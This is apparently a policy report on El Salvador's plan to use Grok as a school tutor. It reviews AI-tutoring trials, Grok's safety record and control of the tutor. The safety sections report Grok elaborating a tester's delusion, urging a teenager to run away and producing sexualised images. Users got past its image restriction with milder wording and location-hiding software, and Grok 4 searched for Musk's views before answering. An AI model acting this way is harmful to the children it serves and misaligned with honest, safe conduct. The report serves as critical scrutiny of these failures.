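Every test has its own scale, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD). If a test's scores have an SD of 20 marks and the tutored group averages six marks more than the untutored group, the effect is 0.3 SD. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it. Most effects in education are smaller. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. They also averaged 14 experiments on AI and learning and got 0.19 SD, with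 a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29.

### Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In a World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State, in June and July 2024. They invited pupils at nine public schools, most of them about 15 years old, and offered places by lottery to those who wanted to join. The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, in which pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The control group got no extra lessons.

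Teachers supervised the sessions instead of teaching in the usual sense. After three days of training, they opened each session with a prepared prompt on a topic from the first-year curriculum. The prompt set the chatbot up as a tutor that would help pupils learn and not simply give them answers. They then walked around to keep the pairs on task.

Pupils with a place in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher than the control group on the final test. The test included questions about AI and digital skills, which pupils would be expected to answer better after six weeks with a chatbot. The effect was about 0.24 SD in English alone, and 0.21 SD on the schools' regular third-term exam, which covered the whole year's English. The exam result is the most persuasive because the schools set the exam independently of the researchers.

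The final test was missed by 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of the control group, but the effect remained positive when the researchers allowed for this. A more basic limitation is that the programme gave pupils up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. An ordinary after-school English class might have achieved part of the same gain.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning in normal mathematics lessons, with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 12 schools. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that tends to respond with questions rather than answers. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions. After eight weeks, the pupils using Guided Learning were 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the control group. Google was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be welcome,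 but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In both countries, pupils who were already stronger gained the most, as did better-off pupils in Nigeria. These trials suggest that the Salvadoran tutor could widen the gap between pupils even while helping nearly all of them, whereas the project's supporters expect it to help most where schools are weakest.

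### How a chatbot can raise practice scores and lower exam scores

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. It ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. All the pupils later took a test without AI. The results below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

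| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | Baseline | Baseline |
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The pupils with GPT Base had relied on it for answers and learned less from the practice, though their practice scores alone would have suggested that they had learned more. The tutors in El Salvador will regularly produce practice scores too. The ministry could see pupils getting twice as many exercises right in a term when they had learned nothing extra.

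GPT Base was also instructed to act as a mathematics tutor, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent harm to pupils' learning. If a supplier gave Salvadoran pupils the ordinary Grok chatbot with a similar instruction, the result could be much the same. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the test than those with textbooks, so withholding answers doesn't guarantee that pupils learn more.

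Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let half of them use AI. Those students scored 0.28 SD higher than the rest on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although the later result is less certain. But the students had little to gain by finishing early, because they had little else to do with the time, while a 13-year-old with homework to get through has a much stronger reason to copy.

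### Two years in Tennessee

Trials of six or eight weeks may be too short for early enthusiasm to wear off. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils used Khan Academy, a free library of lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set up to coach rather than give answers. They used both during the schools' existing daily remedial mathematics sessions, so they got no extra teaching time.

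The effect was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, or up to 0.14 for a full year of active participation. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. When pupils made mistakes in an exercise session, they asked it for help only 17% of the time. Most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

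Most of the Tennessee pupils said little to their tutor, even though it was well designed and they had devices and school time set aside for practice. A tutor can't work out why a child thinks 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 if the child never replies to its questions. Salvadoran pupils could use Grok just as little and still count towards xAI's target.

### Younger children and Spanish speakers

Most of these trials involved teenagers or university students. There is less evidence on younger children, and the Salvadoran project may include first graders. In Ghana, 637 pupils aged 8 to 14 took part in a trial of Rori, an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pupils with the tutor gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, while the others gained 2.12. A quarter of the pupils had dropped out by then. De Simone and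 colleagues give the effect as 0.36 standard deviations for an hour a week.

Another option for young children is to let AI advise a human tutor. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, most of them Hispanic and from poor families. Their online tutors could ask a program called Tutor CoPilot to suggest what to write next. The short test after a lesson was passed by 66% of pupils whose tutors had the program and 62% of those whose tutors didn't. Pupils of the lower-rated tutors gained nine percentage points. The trial didn't measure whether the gains lasted beyond the lesson. The software cost about $20 per tutor per year. El Salvador's ministry could give its in-person tutors this kind of help without having children talk to a chatbot.

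There doesn't yet seem to be a completed trial of a chatbot tutor in Spanish-speaking Latin American schools. The closest is a trial the World Bank is still running in Peru on how to design tutors that build lasting skills. The bank has put an AI mathematics tutor and careers coach into 85 public schools in Lima, and about 4,500 final-year secondary pupils had used them by July 2026.

None of these trials tested Grok, and neither xAI nor the government seems to have cited one that did. The World Bank concluded from its work in Peru that results depend more on the teaching framework around a model than on the model's sophistication, so the lack of a Grok trial may matter less than it seems. But the design of the Salvadoran tutor isn't public, so it is hard to know which of the trials it resembles.

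### Learning software in Salvadoran schools

*The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (Büchel, Jakob and colleagues, 2021) reports on a good trial held in El Salvador in 2018, before chatbots arrived. It covered 198 classes in grades 3 to 6 in Morazán, a poor and rural department. Some classes had two extra 90-minute mathematics lessons a week for six months. In some of these lessons, a hired teacher taught without software. In others, each child used an offline version of Khan Academy on a laptop, with either a hired teacher or a supervisor who was told not to help with the mathematics.

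| Extra lessons | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Teacher only | 0.15 |
| Khan Academy with a supervisor | 0.21 |
| Khan Academy with a teacher | 0.24 |

Unlike the Nigerian trial, this one can separate the software from the extra hours. Most of the gain came from having more lessons. The software added up to about 0.09 SD, and even that difference could be chance. It had a clearer advantage in large classes: with 27 pupils, the teacher's extra lessons had no measurable effect, while the Khan Academy lessons still added 0.14 to 0.17 SD. (Two of the researchers also led, as volunteers, the Swiss charity that supports the organisation's work in El Salvador.)

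The government should therefore compare Grok with software like Khan Academy, not only with ordinary lessons. Khan Academy is free, has a full Spanish version and has already worked offline in the kind of rural school that will be hardest to connect. In Tennessee, adding the AI tutor Khanmigo to it made little visible difference. Grok would have to do better than Khanmigo to justify the internet connections and supervision it needs.

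### Human tutors on the telephone

An even simpler programme, which required no smartphone or internet connection, sent Salvadoran children mathematics problems by text message and had a human tutor call them once a week. Zoido, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Tutoring with Low-tech means to Accelerate Learning*, tested it with 3,440 children aged 9 to 14 in three poor departments. A randomly chosen half were offered eight calls of about 20 minutes. The tutor started with an operation the child hadn't mastered, such as subtraction, and moved on only once the child could do it.

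Offering children the calls raised their mathematics scores by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on average. About half of these children never took a call, often because nobody answered the telephone. The effect for those who took calls was 0.23 SD. On a second test, the effects were smaller, at 0.08 SD for all children offered calls and 0.16 SD for those who took them. The children didn't improve at adding fractions, which the calls hadn't covered.

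Eight sessions, totaling 160 minutes, cost $38 per pupil. The same amount of spoken conversation with Grok would cost $12.80 at xAI's list price, excluding devices and connections.

The difficulty is finding enough tutors. In the trial, 59 tutors taught 810 children, or about 14 each, so teaching a million children at once would take some 73,000 tutors with the same workload. Calling the 100,000 pupils furthest behind would be more realistic. It would take about 7,300 part-time tutors and cost $3.8 million.

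Results can also vary a lot between countries. *Remote Tutoring in Latin America* (Albornoz, Almeyda Torres and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of similar telephone programmes in seven countries and found an average effect of 0.20 SD. The effect was above 0.5 SD in Brazil and Paraguay and 0.12 SD in El Salvador, while Argentina, Guatemala and Peru showed no statistically clear gain. Because the effects of eight telephone calls can differ this much within one region, a chatbot's success in Nigeria is only a rough guide to what Grok would do in El Salvador.

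### What the better designs have in common

Withholding answers has the most direct support. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some users of an AI tool towards understanding the work rather than having the tool do it. In four of the six, those users did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In Sierra Leone, only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. The response to mistakes matters too. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise system that required pupils to get three answers right in a row. The rule alone didn't improve later scores, but scores showed some signs of improvement when the AI's help was part of that routine.

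The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone both had teachers in the room, but the adult may not have to be a teacher. In Morazán, supervisors who couldn't help with the mathematics did nearly as well as qualified teachers, so much of the benefit may come from having someone who keeps children working. A chatbot also needs somebody who can catch its mistakes, which could be a problem in places like Morazán, where the typical regular mathematics teacher correctly answered only 44% of questions from the grade 2 to 6 curriculum.

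Teachers can misuse AI too. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a paper on an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu, a co-author, thinks that teachers let AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered.

Matching the curriculum seems to help. The Nigerian sessions followed what pupils were covering in class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) similarly reports an effect of 0.32 SD for adults using AI tools that their course instructors had designed. But following the curriculum too closely would leave many Salvadoran children behind. In Morazán, third graders got only 27% of first- and second-grade mathematics questions right, and even sixth graders got only 57%. Many sixth graders would find a tutor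 that started with sixth-grade work far too hard. The telephone tutors avoided this problem by testing each child first.

Spending enough time with the tutor may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. The Sierra Leonean trial set a target of 12 hours in eight weeks, and 69% of pupils reached it. In Nigeria, pupils attended 72% of sessions on average, and each extra session added about 0.03 standard deviations. Both trials scheduled time with the tutor and put an adult in charge. The Tennessee trial also scheduled practice, but talking to the tutor was optional.

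These results suggest some questions for the ministry and its suppliers:

- If a pupil asks for the answer five times in a row, does the tutor give in?
- Who is in the room, and can that adult see what the pupil and the tutor have written?
- Does the tutor test each child first, and will it go back two or three grades if necessary?
- How many minutes a week does the typical pupil spend with it, and how often do pupils write to it after a mistake?
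- How do its pupils do on a paper test without AI, compared with pupils who spent the same time on ordinary learning software?

The suppliers could answer most of these from their own logs. The last one requires a trial.

### The trials and the pilot's implied gain

If the programme caused all of the pilot's 129-point lead over the national average in mathematics, its effect would be about 1.7 SD, based on the earlier assumption that one SD is 75 points. The table shows the trial results converted to the same scale.

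| Trial | Length | Effect (SD) | Equivalent in PISA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | 6 weeks | 0.24 | 18 |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 8 weeks | 0.26 | 19 |
| Turkey, hint-giving chatbot | 4 sessions | About 0 | About 0 |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Per school year | 0.06 to 0.08 | 5 to 6 |
| El Salvador, Khan Academy with a teacher | 6 months | 0.24 | 18 |
| El Salvador, telephone tutoring | 8 weeks | 0.12 | 9 |
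| Pilot, if the programme explains the whole gap | 10 or 11 months | 1.7 | 129 |

The implied effect is about nine times the average of the 14 AI experiments. The conversion probably also overstates the trials' effects, because most of the trials tested what pupils had just practised, while PISA for Schools draws on many years of learning.

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported an effect of similar size, with pupils who had a personal human tutor doing about 2 SD better than pupils in ordinary classes. Later research has not supported this figure. Structured human tutoring programmes average 0.29 SD, according to Contractor and Reyes. If the pilot had really added 1.7 SD, its effect would have been almost six times that average.

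Reports of "years of learning" make the trial results look closer to the pilot's than they are. De Simone and colleagues equate the 0.31 SD gain in Nigeria with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which fits an estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. But in Morazán, Büchel and colleagues equated effects of 0.21 to 0.24 SD with 0.6 of a school year. At that rate the Nigerian gain would equal less than one Salvadoran school year, because the Morazán conversion assumes that pupils learn more in a normal year.

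The Nigerian researchers make one projection in the pilot's range, that a full school year of their programme would add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. This assumes that later sessions would add as much as early ones, which nobody has tested. The Tennessee trial lasted two years and found no gain near that size.

The modernisation programme changes more than tutoring, so its total effect could well exceed the effect found in any single trial. If the Salvadoran tutors matched the full Nigerian effect (23 points), the other parts of the programme added as much as telephone tutoring (9 points), and better teacher attendance added 5 or 6 points, the total would still be under 40 points. That would be an excellent result for one year, but would leave more than two thirds of the gap with Germany to explain.

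## Whether Grok is safe for children

The public version of Grok is not safe for children, according to a detailed independent test that ended in January 2026. A school tutor built on the same model could leave out the most dangerous features, but neither announcement of the December agreement commits xAI to doing that. There seems to be no published safety test of a version for Salvadoran pupils.

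### Grok's record since July 2025

In July 2025 Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code and instructions around the chatbot, which had led it to echo extremist posts by X users. It removed the code and said the language model itself was not the cause.

xAI introduced its AI companions the same month. These are animated characters, each with its own personality, and some of them are designed for romantic or sexual conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that users could unlock clothing for a character by talking to it regularly, and that the app sent notifications inviting them back. xAI meant the sexual characters for adults and was still offering them six months later. Users who give an age under 18 are supposed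 to get only Good Rudi, a red panda.

By December 2025, France was investigating Grok over a post about Auschwitz. According to *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education*, the post repeated a false claim about the purpose of the gas chambers that is common among Holocaust deniers. Grok's account later posted a correction, but X did not explain how the mistake happened.

The largest scandal was over sexualised images. xAI had launched an image generator in August 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult material, according to the news report *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*. Users found that they could tag Grok under someone's photograph on X and have a sexualised version posted publicly. Some had apparently done this since June or July, but it became a craze in December. By early January 2026, there were nearly 6,700 sexualised images or requests for them an hour, according to a Bloomberg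 report cited by Common Sense Media. Most of the victims were women and girls.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 illegal images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scaled that figure up from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

xAI's first fix, on 9 January, was to limit the image tool on X to paying subscribers. Many people could still use it with free accounts, and subscribers could still undress people in photographs. On 15 January xAI restricted the editing of real people's images. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that this applied only where such images are illegal. Common Sense Media's testers still found it fairly easy to get revealing images of real people from a free account. Milder wording got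 round the restriction, as did software that hides a user's location. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

X and xAI blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking". SpaceX's AI subsidiary, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave much the same explanation in November 2026, saying that "bad actors" had misused the tool. It said that it had promptly tightened protections, and that it acts against offenders' accounts and informs the police. However, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Musk's companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was lagging behind its rivals.

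If the company's account is right, it will presumably protect children as well as it can once it knows about a weakness, but if Jones is right, the Salvadoran government would have to write the safeguards into the contract and check them itself. The size of xAI's safety team is some evidence for Jones's view. According to internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported and Vergnolle cites, Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

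### Where the cases stand

| Authority | Action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Inquiry into Holocaust-denying output, open by December 2025 | Outcome unclear |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Both lifted the block within weeks |
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 | Open, but narrower since October |
| California | Attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 | Outcome unclear |
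| European Commission | Opened a case about Grok on X on 26 January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 | At an early stage |

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their own services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that the European case would assess whether X had done this properly when it added Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

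xAI and the Salvadoran government plan to write the safety rules for their own tutor. X's reports are a discouraging precedent, because a company that assesses itself can leave out the product that causes the problems.

The EU separately fined X 120 million euros in late 2025 for other breaches. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July. That decision didn't settle the Grok case. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026, though Vergnolle doubts new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

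Ofcom's investigation into X focuses less on children now than it did in January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about X's duties to children so that it could concentrate on illegal content, which includes sexual images of children. Ofcom made no findings on that part and may return to it. The age-check fault was also not directly related to the reports about Grok, so the October decision doesn't clear Grok on child safety.

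Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. But its powers are limited when a chatbot isn't part of a social network, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. A school tutor would probably be separate from any social network. The British and European Commission cases are about what happened on X, so even a ruling against the company wouldn't show how a tutor behaves in a classroom.

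### The test with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. The testers tried the phone app, the website and Grok's account on X, with free and paid subscriptions. They used text, voice, images, video and companions, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. In the app, some accounts gave a true age and others a false one. The testers avoided tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

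| How a teenager reaches Grok | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Website | It did not ask for an age and offered all the adult features |
| App, with a false adult birth date | The full adult version |
| App, with a true age and Kids Mode on | Fewer features, but still sexualised images, sexual conversation and demeaning jokes |
| Grok's account on X | Looser rules than in the app, including specific guidance on drugs and violence for a 14-year-old's account |

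Grok also failed badly in ordinary typed conversation. When a tester described hearing voices, it elaborated on the delusion and did not suggest getting help. It supported testers' reluctance to talk to an adult about their mental health, and responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. It also missed clues such as mentions of homework and teachers, so it kept treating obvious schoolchildren as adults.

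Some of the worst answers were about school. Grok told a tester how to make teachers cry and how to get expelled. Klein (2026) reports in the American newspaper *Education Week* that Grok accused education officials of having teachers manipulate pupils, and urged a user posing as a teenager to run away from home.

Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". It gave the same rating on seven of eight principles and "High" on the eighth, responsible use of data. It credited Grok with following long conversations well. In *Grok by xAI*, it advises parents that nobody under 18 should use the product.

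The test has several limits as evidence about El Salvador:

- It describes failures without saying how often they happened. One shocking reply in ten conversations would be far worse than one in ten thousand.
- None of the accounts belonged to a child under 13.
- The published examples are in English.
- The results describe Grok as it was on 16 January 2026. xAI has released new models since then, and they may be better or worse.
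- Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals, since 2024. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a repeat by someone else would be worth having.

Other chatbots also did badly. Common Sense Media rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "High Risk", according to *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens*, because they were essentially the adult product with some filters added. By September 2025 it had rated Meta AI and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, unacceptable, Perplexity high risk, ChatGPT moderate risk, and Anthropic's Claude, which is for adults, minimal risk. The reviews took place at different times and covered different features, so the ranking is only approximate, but Grok was in the lowest category, well below ChatGPT and Claude.

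Common Sense Media also reviews Khanmigo, the AI tutor in the Tennessee trial, separately from the general chatbots. Grok's school version should get its own review too, once somebody can test it.

### Pupils below xAI's minimum age

xAI's terms of service set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission from 13 to 17, as Common Sense Media reports. The terms also warn users that they may come across coarse language, sexual situations and violence. But the Salvadoran project may start in first grade.

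Pupils who start first grade at seven turn 13 around seventh grade, so those in the first six of the twelve grades would be too young for the public version of Grok. Because many teenagers drop out, those six grades contain more than half the pupils. If xAI reached all 1.127 million public school pupils, well over 560,000 of them would be below its minimum age of 13.

Giving pupils Grok wouldn't necessarily break any rule, because xAI's ordinary terms apply to people who sign up for the public service, and a contract with a government can replace them. But neither announcement includes replacement terms. Under the ordinary terms, hundreds of thousands of older pupils would also need a parent's permission, and it isn't clear whether schools will ask for it or the education ministry will decide on the parents' behalf.

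A tutor for first graders also needs different safeguards. The youngest pupils would have to talk to it, and the software has less time to check live speech than a typed reply. A seven-year-old may not understand that the friendly voice isn't a person. The app's voice modes for users under 18 were a story time and a trivia game, which are very different from a mathematics lesson. A tutor safe for 16-year-olds could still be unsuitable for first grade, so the government would need evidence for each age group.

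### What a school version can change

The public chatbot is a language model with a set of features and rules around it. A developer can keep the model and replace nearly everything else. In a well-designed school version, a pupil's message would go through six steps:

1. The pupil logs in with an account from the school, so the software knows the pupil's grade and doesn't have to trust a birth date.
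2. A filter checks the message. This is usually a separate program that looks for things like sexual content or signs of self-harm, and it can block the message or alert an adult.
3. The software adds its system instructions, a hidden text that the model receives with the message. They might tell it to teach third-grade fractions, avoid other subjects and give hints instead of answers.
4. The model writes a reply.
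5. A second filter checks the reply before the pupil sees it.
6. The software records the conversation and shows it to the teacher, or at least shows the parts that need attention.

The image generator, the companions and the link to X are separate features that the developer can leave out. If it does, pupils can't turn them on with a cleverly worded prompt.

The model itself is harder to change. A tutor built on it inherits its factual errors and habits, such as going along with whatever the user says or answering a cruel joke with another. System instructions make these less likely, but they only influence the model's predictions, so they can't guarantee any particular reply. Their influence can also weaken as a conversation grows longer. This may be why Good Rudi began to reply with adult companions' voices and sexual content after long conversations with testers.

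| Problem with public Grok | What a school version could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | Leave out the image tools | Almost fully solved |
| Sexual companions | Leave them out | Almost fully solved |
| Harmful replies spreading in public | Cut the link to X | Almost fully solved |
| False ages | Use school accounts | Mostly solved, unless pupils share accounts |
| Conspiracy theories | Limit the subjects and check replies | Reduced |
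| Bad replies to a child in distress | Alert a trained adult | Reduced, if an adult responds |
| Safeguards that weaken over time | Keep sessions short and start each one afresh | Reduced |
| Wrong explanations | Use checked lesson material | Reduced |

The announcements confirm none of these measures for El Salvador. xAI's statement lists no filters or disabled features. Teachers log in to the modernisation programme's platform, and the supplier Kira's schools also have human tutors, but neither fact shows that an adult can read what a pupil writes to Grok.

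Limiting the tutor to school subjects can make it miss a child who needs help. If a girl working on fractions types that she doesn't want to go home today, a filter that looks for words about violence or suicide would find none, and a tutor instructed to discuss only mathematics might reply that they should get back to the exercise. A better tutor would answer kindly, suggest that she talk to her teacher, and alert the teacher at once. The designers have to plan for such messages, because with a million pupils some are certain to come.

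Even a good alert system needs people. With one session a week for 40 weeks, a million pupils would have 40 million sessions a year. Suppose that in one session in 10,000 a pupil mentions something serious, that the filter notices 90% of these, and that it also raises a false alarm in one ordinary session in 1,000. (All three rates are invented.)

| Sessions in a year | Number |
|---|---|
| Pupil mentions something serious | 4,000 |
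| Filter notices it | 3,600 |
| Filter misses it | 400 |
| False alarms | About 40,000 |

Teachers would get about eleven false alarms for every real one, and might stop taking the alerts seriously. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more children in trouble. Schools also need someone who knows how to respond to a real alarm, and Salvadoran public schools have an average of only half a post per school for support staff such as counsellors. A school with no counsellor and one teacher for three grades might have nobody free to act on an alert.

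### How much the public chatbot can predict

Supporters are right that many of Grok's past problems wouldn't carry over to a careful school version. A tutor without an image generator can't make images that undress people. xAI's explanation for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 also supports their view, because a tutor with its own instructions and no feed of posts from X would not have had that fault.

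The Common Sense Media test offers some evidence that the rules around Grok make a real difference to what it writes. Grok rejected debunked conspiracy theories more firmly in the app and on the website than on X, and it used fewer stereotypes in the app. A tutor for one school subject, used with a teacher in the room, would have much tighter rules than any public version.

A public chatbot's poor safety rating also doesn't rule out good use of the underlying model in class. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics with a mode of Gemini in lessons that teachers planned and led, although child-safety reviewers rate Gemini's versions for young users "High Risk". The trial measured learning but did not assess safety.

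Kids Mode is the main reason to doubt that Grok is safe for children. It was xAI's attempt at a version of Grok for young users, with fewer features and stricter rules, so it is the closest public equivalent of a school tutor. It failed even when testers gave their accounts' true ages. xAI had not made a safe version for teenagers by January 2026, a month after it promised a tutor for every public school in El Salvador, so the government shouldn't assume that the school version will be safe.

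Kids Mode was still a general chatbot, and a tutor limited to the lesson would give a child fewer chances to reach harmful material. xAI has also had most of a year to improve its models and filters. These are good reasons to test the tutor before rejecting it, but they don't show that it is safe.

A school version of Grok can't protect pupils from the public version. A child who uses Grok in class may look for it at home and find a website that, at least in January 2026, could be used without giving an age. School tablets might open the same website unless someone has blocked it. Parents could reasonably conclude from the government's choice of Grok that the ordinary app is also suitable for children. The ministry could reduce this risk by giving the tutor a different name, blocking the public version on school devices and warning parents about it. The problem would hardly arise with a tutor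 from a company that has no companion app or social network.

### A test in Spanish, incident reports and an outside audit

The government could learn a lot by testing the tutor's safety in Spanish before it reaches more schools. Adult testers could pose as pupils of different ages and write the way Salvadoran children do, with local slang and spelling mistakes. A filter that works on standard English may miss a threat or a plea for help in that kind of Spanish. Some conversations should be ordinary lessons, while others should include distress, sexual questions, false beliefs and repeated attempts to get round the rules. Some should run for an hour, because Good Rudi's safeguards failed only in long conversations.

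The testers should send the same messages to the tutors from Kira and I Hate Flying Bugs, and publish how often each tutor failed. The results would show whether Grok is unusually risky or whether all AI tutors have similar problems. xAI could also publish a model card, a developer's own summary of a model's safety tests, for the version in the tutor. But a model card would be of limited use unless it covered conversations with children in Spanish, with the tutor's own instructions and filters in place.

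A test of practical size can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If testers had 3,000 conversations with the tutor and found no serious failure, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. With 40 million sessions a year, that would still allow up to 40,000 serious failures. The real number would probably be much lower, since the testers would be trying to provoke failures and most pupils would be doing ordinary schoolwork. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, which is feasible only if software plays most of the pupils.

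The government would have to rely on reports from real classrooms to find rare failures. Every term, it could publish the number of sessions and alerts, how many alerts were real, and how long adults took to respond. Pupils, parents and teachers would also need a simple way to report a bad reply. The number of incidents means little without these measures, because a school where nobody reads the conversations will report none.

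An outside auditor with access to the system instructions, the filters and a sample of conversations with names removed could check whether the image tools and companions are really missing, whether teachers receive the alerts, and whether a pupil can reach public Grok from a school tablet. Neither a test nor incident reports can show these things. The auditor should report to the public as well as to the ministry and xAI, and should be able to recommend a halt.

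These results would apply only to the version tested. The ministry could therefore ask xAI to keep the tutor on one dated release of the model throughout a school year. The next release could be tested during the long holiday, before pupils get it.

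## Who controls what the tutor says and what happens to pupils' data

An AI tutor writes a new answer each time, so its answers are harder for a parent or journalist to check than a textbook, which is the same for every pupil. Several organisations can influence those answers without the pupil knowing.

| Layer | Effect on the answer | Who probably controls it in El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gives the model its facts, habits and opinions | xAI for Grok; for other tutors, whoever made the model |
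| System instructions | Set the tutor's role, subjects and tone | xAI or another supplier, possibly with the ministry |
| Curriculum material | Supplies lessons and exercises | The education ministry, with the suppliers' editors |
| Filters | Block some questions and replies | xAI or another supplier |

Grok's training is the hardest part of the tutor to inspect. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives xAI zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data. Unless xAI tells the ministry more than it tells the public, the ministry can test Grok's answers but can't trace an odd answer to its source.

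System instructions are much easier to change. One new sentence can alter the answers in every school within minutes, and teachers wouldn't see it. If Kira builds its tutor on Grok, Kira presumably writes these instructions, but xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), would keep some control. Its standard terms for business customers, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), let it block particular questions or replies without notice if it reasonably believes someone has broken its rules. They also let either side end the contract on 30 days' notice. The Salvadoran contract may differ, and a government with a million pupils on the system would be unwise to accept that notice period.

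The ministry's strongest tool for controlling what the tutor says is the curriculum material. Software can add a passage from the official textbook to a pupil's question, and the model will usually follow that passage. But the model can still fill gaps from its training, so its answers may not always match the official text.

### Grok's changed instructions in 2025

In May 2025 Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the account's system instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review before staff could change them, and have people monitor the replies around the clock.

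In July users found that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had been searching for the company's or Musk's views in order to align itself with them, and changed its instructions to stop this. Grok has also produced the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk teams with El Salvador to bring Grok chatbot*, a summary of a newspaper report on the Salvadoran deal.

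The cases in May and July need different safeguards. Publishing the instructions would have exposed the change in May. Only testing the model's answers could have revealed the behavior that users noticed in July, because the model could look up Musk even if its instructions didn't mention him.

xAI admitted both faults and acted on them quickly. But people noticed them because Grok was replying in public, where thousands could compare its answers. A school tutor talks to one child at a time, so a similar fault could last much longer.

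Much of the tutor's work may not be political. El Salvador Now reported in November 2025 that the ministry was planning digital lessons in language and mathematics, with teachers and pupils connected to its own platform. A reading passage in those lessons could still be politically slanted, as could the tutor's answer to a question a pupil asks outside the exercise.

### The government's hold on the classroom

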